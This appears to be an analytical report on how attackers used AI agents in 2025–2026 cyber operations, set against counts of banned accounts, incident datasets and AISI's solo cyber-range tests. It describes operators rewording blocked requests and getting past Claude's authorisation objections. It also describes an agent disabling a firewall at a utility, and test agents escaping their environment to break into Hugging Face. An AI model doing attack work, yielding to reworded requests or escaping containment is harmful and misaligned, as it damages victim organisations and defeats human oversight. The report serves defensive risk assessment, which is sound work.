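GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations. At least one member had experience in the security industry, so this was not a group of novices. A lead agent divided the reconnaissance and the work inside victims' networks among many sub-agents that ran in parallel. The group also saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions so an agent could resume a campaign.

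GTG-10007 put much of its effort into finding unknown flaws in security products. Its agents studied the software, suggested where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it, tried the code on a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised it until it worked. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The agents could continue this research while the operators were away.

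The operators still built the workflows, read their output and took part when an attack gained access to a network. They did this hands-on work only against victims in China, although the automated workflows looked for targets around the world. Anthropic gives no reason. The agents may have found more openings than the operators had time to follow up, or the group may have had other reasons to start in its own country.

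### Who did the four jobs

In the table, "probably" marks an inference from how the investigators describe the work, and "unclear" means that the published accounts don't settle it.

| Case | Operator | Choosing targets | Splitting the work | Checking results | Repairing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OALABS case | Low-skilled intruder | Probably the intruder | Claude | Claude tested whether it had access | The intruder reworded blocked requests |
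| Gambit ransomware case | Criminal of unclear skill | Unclear for the organisations; Claude ranked the databases inside one of them | Probably the operator, one request at a time | Unclear | Claude tried and disabled a firewall; the operator overcame a refusal |
| GTG-50014 | Experienced criminals | The operators, helped by automated searches for exposed credentials | The AI, from a general goal | Software tested the stolen credentials | The AI, by trying again |
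| Six-hour credential theft | Criminal of unclear skill | Probably scanning that the AI managed | The attacker's playbooks and the AI | Unclear | The AI, during the run |
| GTG-50029 | Lone activist | Probably the activist | The activist's framework and its sub-agents | Sub-agents vetted findings from several models | The activist and Claude together |
| GTG-20006 | State-linked spies | A human, one target at a time | Workflows that the operator had customised | AI checked whether malware had been detected | AI modified the malware; the operator refined the workflows |
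| GTG-10007 | Trained students and others | The operators set the sectors; automated searches added targets | A lead agent | Tests on lab copies, then the operators | AI revised the code; the operators improved the workflows |

Operators have handed the job of splitting up the work to AI more readily than any other job. Only the Gambit operator seems to have done most of it personally. This makes sense, because people also want coding agents to break large tasks into smaller ones in ordinary work.

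Repair is more mixed. The agents could often fix a failed script or malware that a security product had caught, because they could see the failure and try again. People handled refusals and redesigned workflows. The firewall at the Australian utility shows that an agent's attempted repair can do more harm than the original error.

### Which results need a person to check them

Anthropic thought that the operators of GTG-1002 had to check everything Claude reported. In several of the 2026 cases, software did much of this kind of checking. A program can try stolen passwords or test an exploit on a copy of the vulnerable product. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic also describes, had a workflow that tested whether each finding gave working access before adding it to a report.

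The checking program can be ordinary software. Gambit's August report also covers an operation that searched the internet for accidentally exposed credentials. Its operator had Codex and Claude Code write a program that collected the credentials and tested them against the services they belonged to. In about seven weeks, the program found 2,975 working credentials on 1,742 computers.

For such tasks, real hacking resembles a capture-the-flag challenge, so an agent's solo score may be a fairly good guide. It is probably a worse guide for tasks with no easy test, such as judging whether a firewall change will cut off the network.

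Attackers who skip testing get poor results. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that after the makers of a widely used programming language fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online, and they did not work. The security community had to examine each one. Google blames AI for a flood of such exploits.

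### Safeguards and stolen accounts

The safeguards made little difference in the OALABS and Gambit cases. That weakens one reason for thinking that solo tests, which often run without safeguards, overstate what attackers can do. But the models were fairly old. The OALABS intruder used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation behind the best models of the time. In the cyber operations covered by its September report, Anthropic found no use of its stronger Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards it says greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber work. The cases don't show whether those safeguards kept attackers away or attackers found the older models good enough.

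OALABS doesn't think stricter refusals would solve the problem. They would also block professional security testers, who make the same kinds of requests as criminals, while criminals could switch to less restrictive models. This is a serious objection to judging each request by its wording, but a weaker one to measures that look at an account's activity over time, which is how Anthropic caught GTG-1002.

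Account-level measures also have a weakness, because attackers often use somebody else's account. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service, and mixed the attack traffic with that of the keys' owners. GTG-50014 used one stolen key for about three weeks. Stolen access also removes a limit on spending. Google considers the cost of the best models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security, which also reports incidents in which thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. A bigger budget can help an agent get further, as it did for Mythos Preview in AISI's ranges, so an attacker spending a victim's money could get more out of a model than a tester does.

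### Is skilled direction necessary?

Anthropic claims in a heading that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples only partly support this. GTG-20006 appears to be a professional espionage group, GTG-10007 had trained members, and Anthropic calls the criminals behind cases like GTG-50014 advanced. These cases mostly show that a few people can now do work that used to need a team, which is possible even if AI does not make unskilled people skilled.

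Anthropic also uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have caused without it. This is similar to C − H, but nobody repeated these attacks without AI, so the comparison relies on Anthropic's judgement of what the attackers could have done alone.

The OALABS case is therefore the better evidence, and it refutes the strong form of the claim, since somebody with little evident skill directed an agent into at least 14 companies. It is doubtful how far this extends, because the number 14 is hard to interpret without knowing how well those companies protected themselves and how many others the intruder tried. Even a low success rate can produce many victims if attempts take little effort and the attacker doesn't care who the victims are. If an attack succeeds against only 1 company in 100, someone who needs to get into one particular company will almost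 certainly fail, but someone who can try 1,400 companies should expect about 14 breaches.

The few success rates available for chosen targets vary too much to support firm conclusions. The activist got into at least a third of 42 tracked organisations. Anthropic describes three compromises among roughly 50 targets for GTG-10007, and GTG-1002 compromised a handful of about 30. Political campaign sites may be easier to break into than banks and technology companies, and Anthropic may not use "target" the same way each time, so the higher rate is weak evidence that a lone activist was more skilled than both groups.

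Attackers also no longer need to build their own framework, as GTG-1002 did. Several groups now use open-source frameworks made for legitimate security testing. These are easy to start using, but they mainly exploit simple flaws and leave plenty of traces for defenders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

Skill still mattered in a case that Unit 42 investigated. A Chinese-speaking attacker set up an AI agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, that could find targets and start attacks without human help, but the confirmed impact came from manual exploitation. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, takes a similar view in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. He thinks state-backed attackers keep an edge in long, targeted operations, while AI makes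 it easier for ordinary criminals to get started. The cases fit this view fairly well. Some companies can be broken into without skilled direction, but there is no good example yet of a novice using an agent to get into a well-defended target chosen in advance.

### Do humans only pick targets and review results?

Anthropic says that in most of its cyber cases, humans set the targets and reviewed what the AI had taken. Elsewhere in the report, it says humans also decided how to make money from the results. It also notes that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a human directed every step.

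So the description leaves out a lot of human work in some operations. The Gambit operator chose the next action at several points. GTG-10007's operators took part in live intrusions, and GTG-20006's spies kept revising their workflows. Humans also wrote the playbooks behind the six-hour theft. A tester imitating these attackers would need to do more than name a target and read the final report.

In other operations, humans did less than the description suggests. In August 2026, attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through a print-management product, and Information Age reports that they used language models to compile the target lists. GTG-50020's agents tested websites for weaknesses without supervision, and once the criminal had found a way into one AI company, the same method was tried against about thirty AI companies in four days.

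In September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. In November, according to Help Net Security, it reported that it had for the first time seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws, with no person involved. Google found the evidence on an unprotected server. A system there compared web software before and after a security fix, worked out what the fix had repaired, wrote an exploit and launched it. A note on the server described the system as a pilot.

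These statements are compatible because finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of an attack. The server also held separate scripts for the work after a break-in, and a human had presumably decided what to do with the stolen data. The system also had an easy starting point, since a published fix shows roughly where the flaw is. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, which suggests that Google had not seen one when it published the report.

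## Counts across many banned accounts and reported incidents

The 2026 cases involve attackers whom investigators found especially notable. Counts of many accounts or incidents should give a better idea of what attackers usually do with AI, but two such counts seem to disagree. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and found that few users had Claude help them move around inside a victim's network. In *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public dataset of published attacks, AI did attack work in almost half of the incidents for 2026. At least part of the difference comes from what each one counts.

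### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its own investigators flagged them. Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail to show which hacking techniques the user had been working on, so the sample leaves out some of the accounts Anthropic banned, as well as any it didn't catch. The number of accounts also doesn't equal the number of attacks, because one attacker can hold several accounts and someone who has Claude write malware may never use it.

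Anthropic summarised each account's activity and matched the behaviour in the summary to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. ATT&CK groups techniques under broader goals called tactics, such as avoiding detection or stealing data. The matching gave 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

An ATT&CK label does not record whether a person or an AI carried out the technique. Guru and colleagues count a user under a technique for hiding malicious code inside legitimate programs if the user had Claude write code to do this. The same label would fit an agent that ran such code on a victim's computer. These data therefore may not distinguish a person who had an AI's help from one who supervised an agent.

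Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known threats, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model able to help with the requested harm, and an interface that makes automation easy |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible harm that AI contributed to |

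Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. If a user gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact because nobody has found a victim, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 60. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to notice people who had built working malware but not yet used it. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't subtract what the user could have done without AI.

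### Mostly preparation

Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used AI to develop capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from the first computer an intruder controls to others in the same network. Claude did this for GTG-1002 when it tried stolen credentials on other machines.

The figure for lateral movement is low even though 80% of the users had misused Claude Code, a coding agent. Most of them seem to have used it for programming, so not everyone who hacks with the help of a coding agent should be counted as the operator of a supervised agent.

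Lateral movement might also be rare for other reasons. An attacker who never gets into a network can't move around in it, and Anthropic may ban some accounts before they reach that stage. The figure is the share of banned users who had Claude's help with lateral movement, which could differ greatly from the share of successful intruders who did.

Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. Part of this link may come from the scoring itself, because people who judge how harmful an account is will take work inside a victim's network more seriously.

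### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, though they accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better models may have contributed too. The vulnerability part of the score depends on how much the model could help, so the same request might score higher with a newer model even if the attacker hadn't changed. The result also depends on where the boundary between low and medium risk lies. If many accounts were just below it, a small increase in scores would move them across.

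The users' behaviour changed less than their scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Capability development fell by 12%, while account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%. Attackers normally do the last two after breaking in, so the change, which Guru and colleagues call subtle, is towards the kind of activity seen in the 2026 cases, where agents worked inside victims' networks.

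### Skill, technique counts and chaining

Guru and colleagues also tested whether skilled users were the riskiest. The risk score included technical skill, so they removed that part before correlating skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user tried had a similar correlation with the risk score, at 0.27.

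The correlation is weak evidence that an operator's skill hardly matters any more. Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and their use of tools, and an expert who gives an agent short instructions can look like a beginner. Such grading errors would normally make a correlation smaller. More importantly, the rest of the score measures how worrying an account is, and unskilled users could be just as worrying as skilled ones while succeeding much less often.

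The case most relevant to tests of agents working alone is GTG-1002, the espionage group that ran Claude Code through its own framework. It got the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk users used about as many, and several low-risk users tried more. Guru and colleagues conclude that GTG-1002 stood out because its framework let Claude chain techniques, carrying out one stage and using the results to choose the next.

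That explanation is plausible, but the score can't confirm it, since none of its three parts measures chaining. GTG-1002 had broken into government organisations, which presumably accounts for many of its impact points. ATT&CK has no category for chaining either, so the study can't show how many of the other 831 accounts did something similar. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add such categories, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

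Even so, the comparison shows that a list of techniques is a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. Tests that score techniques separately have the same weakness. For example, a model might succeed at each of five techniques 80% of the time. If an attack needs all five in a row and the model gets one try at each, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A framework that notices a failure and tries once more raises the success rate to 96% for each stage and about 82% for the whole attack, if the tries are independent. The model's score on each separate technique is still 80%.

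In practice, a second try often fails for the same reason as the first, so the real gain would be smaller. But separate scores for single techniques could overstate the ability of an agent that loses track between stages, or understate that of an agent whose framework or operator catches its failures. A cyber range tests whether an agent can chain techniques together, but it uses the tester's harness rather than an attacker's.

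*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) describes an index of 154 open-source harnesses for offensive security. Fourteen have appeared in real attacks by 26 groups, and seven are linked to confirmed breaches.

### 289 published incidents

Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, built the dataset *AI Hacking Incidents*. Each entry is one operation since 2023 in which, according to a published report, the attackers used AI or were credibly suspected of using it. On 17 November 2026, the dataset had 289 entries. AI assisted a human in 197, operated semi-autonomously in 67, and ran the attack on its own in 25.

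The dataset also gives yearly counts of incidents in which AI "did attack work". They total 92, the combined number of semi-autonomous incidents and incidents that AI ran on its own.

| Year | Incidents | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The total includes many crimes that involve no hacking in the usual sense. Judging by their titles, all five incidents from 2023 and at least 10 of the 27 from 2024 concern cloned voices or faked faces. They include a fake kidnapping, a romance scam and several attempts to impersonate chief executives. In these cases the AI only produces a voice or a face, so they tend to be classed as "assisted", which lowers the share of incidents in which AI did attack work. The share for 2024 would still be zero without them, because AI did no attack work in the other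 17 incidents either.

*AI Hacking Incidents* grades 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. The grades concern whether the attackers used AI, not how much of the attack the AI ran, which is harder to establish. An incident is "confirmed" if a model provider, a victim, a government or the main investigator has stated, with evidence, that AI was involved. Only 57 of the 289 incidents have two or more independent publishers, so in most cases the account of how much the AI did comes from a single organisation.

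Some of the rise from 0% to 45% is probably real, because it is large and fits with the case reports and the improvement in models over the same period. But attacks run by AI are more newsworthy than attacks in which somebody asked a chatbot to translate an email, and this could distort the share a great deal. Suppose AI runs 50 of the 1,000 attacks that involve it. If investigators publish 20 of those 50 and only 24 of the other 950, AI-run attacks make up 5% of the total but 45% of the published cases.

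This distortion may grow as AI use becomes routine. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers now expect AI to play some part in attacks generally. If they are right, investigators may stop mentioning a chatbot that helped with a script, and the share of published incidents in which AI did the attacking would rise even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same. An agent that leaves no recognisable traces can also be mistaken for a person, which biases that share downward.

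Neither of these counts gives a success rate. Anthropic didn't record how many organisations the 832 users tried to break into. The press seldom reports failed attacks, so the 79 incidents from 2026 can't show how often operators with a supervised agent succeed (C), let alone how often the same people would have succeeded without AI (H).

### What industry reports call autonomous

Security companies have published broader judgements about autonomy, based partly on the same cases. A July 2026 report by the research arm of Check Point, a security firm, found that in the previous twelve months AI had automated significant parts of intrusions for the first time, according to The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* (2026). GTG-1002 is one of the report's main examples. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic also gave Verizon 11 months of the data behind its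 832-account study for Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. If these reports agree with Anthropic about AI-enabled attacks, it is partly because they used Anthropic's evidence.

Check Point's other main example shows how loosely people use the word "autonomous". Between December 2025 and February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Claude generated and ran only about three-quarters of the commands on the compromised computers. It also repeatedly questioned whether the attacker had authorisation, and the attacker had to find ways around its objections. The Straits Times still lists this among attacks that AI carried out autonomously. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) uses the more careful phrase "minimal human direction" for the intrusions that Check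 Point describes.

On 5 November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced that attackers had gone beyond using AI for productivity and were deploying malware that used AI in live operations. In its report of 12 February 2026, the group still emphasised the use of AI for productivity, in tasks such as reconnaissance and writing malware. By 11 May, it was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use of generative models.

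None of that required an AI to run a whole attack, which the group had still not observed when it reported on 8 September. One Chinese-linked espionage group had tried to build an automated framework with Google's Gemini, but Help Net Security reports that Google disabled that group's accounts and other assets before the framework was built. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) adds that humans were still involved and many of the techniques were at the testing stage.

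On 16 November, Google announced its next report under the headline *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The headline goes further than the evidence, since the pilot system Google had found automated only part of an attack.

A day after that announcement, *AI Hacking Incidents* listed 25 attacks that AI had run on its own. Google may not have observed most of them, or the dataset may use a looser standard and include attacks where a person chose the target and then left the agent alone. Attacks of that kind would be the closest real counterpart to a test of an AI agent working alone. Either way, the 25 attacks are a minority, since the dataset also lists 67 semi-autonomous ones.

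## What agents achieve when tested alone

Unlike counts of published incidents, tests of agents working alone can give a success rate, because the testers know how many attempts they started. By late 2026, the best agents were at or near the maximum score on many of these tests, including one that its designers had expected to stay difficult into 2027. These scores may overstate or understate an operator's chances against a real organisation, because some test conditions make hacking easier than it would be in practice and others make it harder.

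### One run from start to finish

In AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, the agent started on a computer with network access and a standard set of security-testing tools, but no login details for the simulated company. Its goal was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division and prove it by recovering a particular secret from them. According to Help Net Security, AISI gave the agent only this objective.

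From then on, the model reads what it has found so far and writes a command, and the harness runs the command and returns the output. This repeats until the agent recovers the secret, gives up or uses up its budget. Nobody answers the agent's questions or points out its mistakes. Software can score the result, as in a CTF. On a range with separate steps, the testers can also count how many the agent completed.

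Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each run on The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that many tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Both cost much less than the 20 hours of expert work that AISI thinks a human would need to complete the attack.

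A model's output is partly random, so the same model can succeed in one run and fail in the next. AISI therefore typically gives a model five attempts at each short challenge and ten at a range. Ten attempts still give only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate. If it succeeds in 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Even if it succeeds in 12 of 12, the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 74%.

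For an attacker who can try again, the chance that at least one run succeeds also matters more than the average result. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, if the runs are independent. A failed run on a practice range wastes only tokens, but on a real network it may alert the victim, which makes later attempts harder.

### Short challenges

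AISI sorts its short challenges into four levels, from tasks for a technically minded beginner, such as a data analyst, to tasks for an expert with at least ten years in security. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level.

A newer version of Mythos Preview soon exceeded what part of the test could measure. It completed all six of the AISI challenges that would take an expert eight hours or more, and did so on every attempt, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI uses these challenges to estimate a model's time horizon, defined here as how long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of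 the time. Without the token limit, the latest models fail so rarely that AISI can't calculate their time horizons. AISI keeps the limit so it can compare new models with old ones, and accepts that the results understate what the new ones can do.

Public challenge sets have the same problem. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which success rates on CTFs rose from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. It also cites a 93% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a set of CTFs that researchers often use to compare models. With scores this close to the maximum, researchers can no longer use the test to tell the strongest models apart.

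Agents haven't mastered every skill, though. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on individual tasks in both network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws. On tasks about avoiding detection, its rate was 52%, hardly better than the 51% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In most solo tests, nobody is trying to detect the agent, so this weakness rarely affects its score.

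Agents may also be weaker against unfamiliar flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which the security company MindFort describes as a set of 20 serious flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post and secondary source for these figures. The model may have learned about the older flaws during training, or the newer flaws may simply be harder. If it did learn about the older flaws, the 100% score overstates how well it would do against a flaw nobody has written about. The score could still be a fair guide to attacks on organisations that haven't installed old security fixes, many of which are attacked by criminals.

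### Whole networks

The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four separate parts of a network. Another of AISI's ranges, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment.

| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
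| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself that the later version of Mythos Preview is better. If the two versions were equally good, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

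A count of completed runs doesn't show how far the other runs got. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. An average, in turn, doesn't show how much the runs varied. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, but three of those runs completed all 32, so the seven that failed averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Most of Mythos Preview's lead came from its three complete runs. Perhaps a few hard steps in the middle stop most runs, and an agent that gets past them finds the rest easier.

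The distinction matters for human-directed hacking because an operator can help when an agent gets stuck. An agent that reliably completes 16 steps and then stops would score zero on completions, but it might be very useful to an operator who can do the seventeenth. The operator also might not want a full takeover, since an intruder can steal data well before the end of the chain.

How much the operator needs to know depends on why the agent stopped. GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could come from a lack of hacking skill or an inability to sustain a long plan. An operator with little expertise might help an agent that has lost track of its plan by reminding it what it was doing, but if the agent lacks the skill for a step, somebody has to supply it.

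An agent that fails a test completely may also be capable of later steps in the attack chain that it never reached. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary office systems in Cooling Tower, so its failure there doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

### The range that AISI expected to last

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra attempted it over four days in mid-November, shortly before the model's release. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6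 Astra.

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted attack path, so AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) treats the models' success as evidence that they can find paths nobody planted. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models are in its "Critical" category for cyber capability.

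Irregular's results seem to conflict with AISI's. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, yet the same model took over AISI's hardened network in every run it finished. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". AISI's network had separate zones for office work, administration and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that watched for malicious activity. But AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the security fixes released from September 2026 onwards.

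The network was also small and simple, with no real users, cloud services or forgotten old systems. This probably made it easier to attack in some ways and harder in others, since such clutter slows an intruder down but also contains weaknesses. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

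### Conditions that make the score too high

Several features of the tests make the solo score too high an estimate of how often an operator with the same model would succeed against a real organisation chosen in advance.

In The Last Ones, nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. It can scan every computer and retry failed attempts as often as its budget allows. An agent that behaves like this in a monitored network may be locked out before it makes any progress. Irregular's figure of 52% suggests that even strong agents aren't reliably stealthy.

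The testers have also usually put weaknesses into the target, so there is a way through and persistence helps. A real network may contain no weakness that the agent can find within its budget. Zero Energy is more realistic in this respect. Another problem is that people post solutions to public challenges online, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues observed agents retrieving them.

AISI's ranges also begin after the intruder has gained access, which can be the hardest part of a real attack. If an operator gains access to 1 in 5 chosen organisations, and the agent completes the takeover from there 60% of the time, the overall success rate is 12%. The ranges don't overstate success in this way for an attacker who already has stolen access, like the ransomware operator Gambit Security investigated.

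A configuration error on Zero Energy made the head start larger by letting the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the network's outer computers. Mathur says AISI plans to correct this in the next version, which will have two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing results from the two should show how much the head start helps.

Finally, AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to get round safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures don't measure the share of attacks prevented, because an attacker can rephrase a request or switch to another model, as some did in 2026. But a long attack needs many requests to get through, and each refusal gives the company another chance to notice the account. The safeguards will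 probably reduce success more with the newest models than they did in the OALABS case, where the intruder used older ones.

### Conditions that make the score too low

An agent tested alone has no one to correct it, so if it misreads a result early on, it may spend the rest of its budget on a false lead that an operator would have spotted quickly. Its score understates what it could do with an operator only if the operator's interventions help more often than they hurt.

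The budget also limits what agents achieve, and AISI expects the most recent models would gain the most from a higher one. A run costs $85, and an attacker who cared about one target could easily afford ten times as much. AISI's 2.5-million-token limit on short challenges is far tighter.

Testers also tend to use simple harnesses. AISI writes that its own simple harness lowers success rates on the short challenges. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which an adversary improved an agent's capability by over 40% within the experiment's limit on computing power. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that "evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk", because the threat comes from the model together with its harness and tools. The consultancy has an interest in selling cyber defence, but AISI's remarks about its own harness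 support the same conclusion.

Finally, a test assigns the agent one target, whereas many criminals can move on when a target proves difficult. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so running it against 100 similar networks would cost around $17,000 if failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

These biases don't cancel out predictably, because their size depends on the target. A company with outdated software and nobody watching the network resembles The Last Ones, so the lack of defenders in the test makes little difference, and the limits on budget and harness may matter more. For a bank with analysts on duty all night, the lack of defenders could easily be the largest bias.

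### What happens when somebody fights back

In attack/defence competitions, each team gets an identical vulnerable computer, which it must protect while attacking the other team's. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 such matches between teams of AI agents. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.

The attackers got into the opposing computer in 28.3% of cases (13 of 46), and only one gained full control. The most common result was a draw in which neither side captured a flag. The defenders fixed at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases. But a defender can easily stop attacks by breaking the service it should protect. When Balassone and colleagues counted a defense as successful only if the service also stayed fully available, the success rate fell to 23.9%. It fell to 15.2% when they also required that no attacker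 got in.

No attacker faced the same computers without a defender, so it is unclear how much the defenders contributed to the attackers' low success rate. The 15-minute limit on each match may have stopped more attacks than the defending agents did. Sonnet 4 is also much weaker than the models that solved AISI's ranges.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The defender made the computers harder to break into, watched for intrusions and responded to them during the attack.

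| Simulated network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Test network with 6 computers | All flags captured | None, with the best defence |
| Test network with 30 computers | All flags captured | None, with the best defence |
| Military intelligence exercise | All 16 computers taken over | None |
| Company network | 11 of 13 computers taken over | About 6, at a third of the speed |

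The effect is very large, but the defenders had unusual advantages. In one defensive set-up, a single agent had full administrative access to every computer from the start. Runs on the test networks lasted 60 minutes, and a defender based on Opus 4.6 finished its first round of strengthening the network in 4 to 15 minutes. Many attacks may therefore have failed because the agent had already closed the openings, rather than because it caught an intruder. Few companies could change the settings on all their computers this quickly without disrupting their work, and Balassone and colleagues' results show how much harder defence becomes when services have to keep running.

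On the company network, probably the most realistic case, the attacker still took over about half as many computers as before. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used a smaller model as the defender, it detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over as many computers as it had with no defender. Detecting an attacker may therefore achieve nothing if the defender can't respond competently.

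Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they used, and others work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied some of the networks. Both companies benefit if people conclude that ranges need AI defenders. The attacking agent also worked without a human operator. An operator who noticed the defender might have told the agent to wait, work more quietly or try a different organisation.

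### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2026, agents being tested also reached organisations nobody had meant them to attack. The most serious known case came in July, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable AI models. Booz Allen describes an AI that found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another company's live network. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was not involved.

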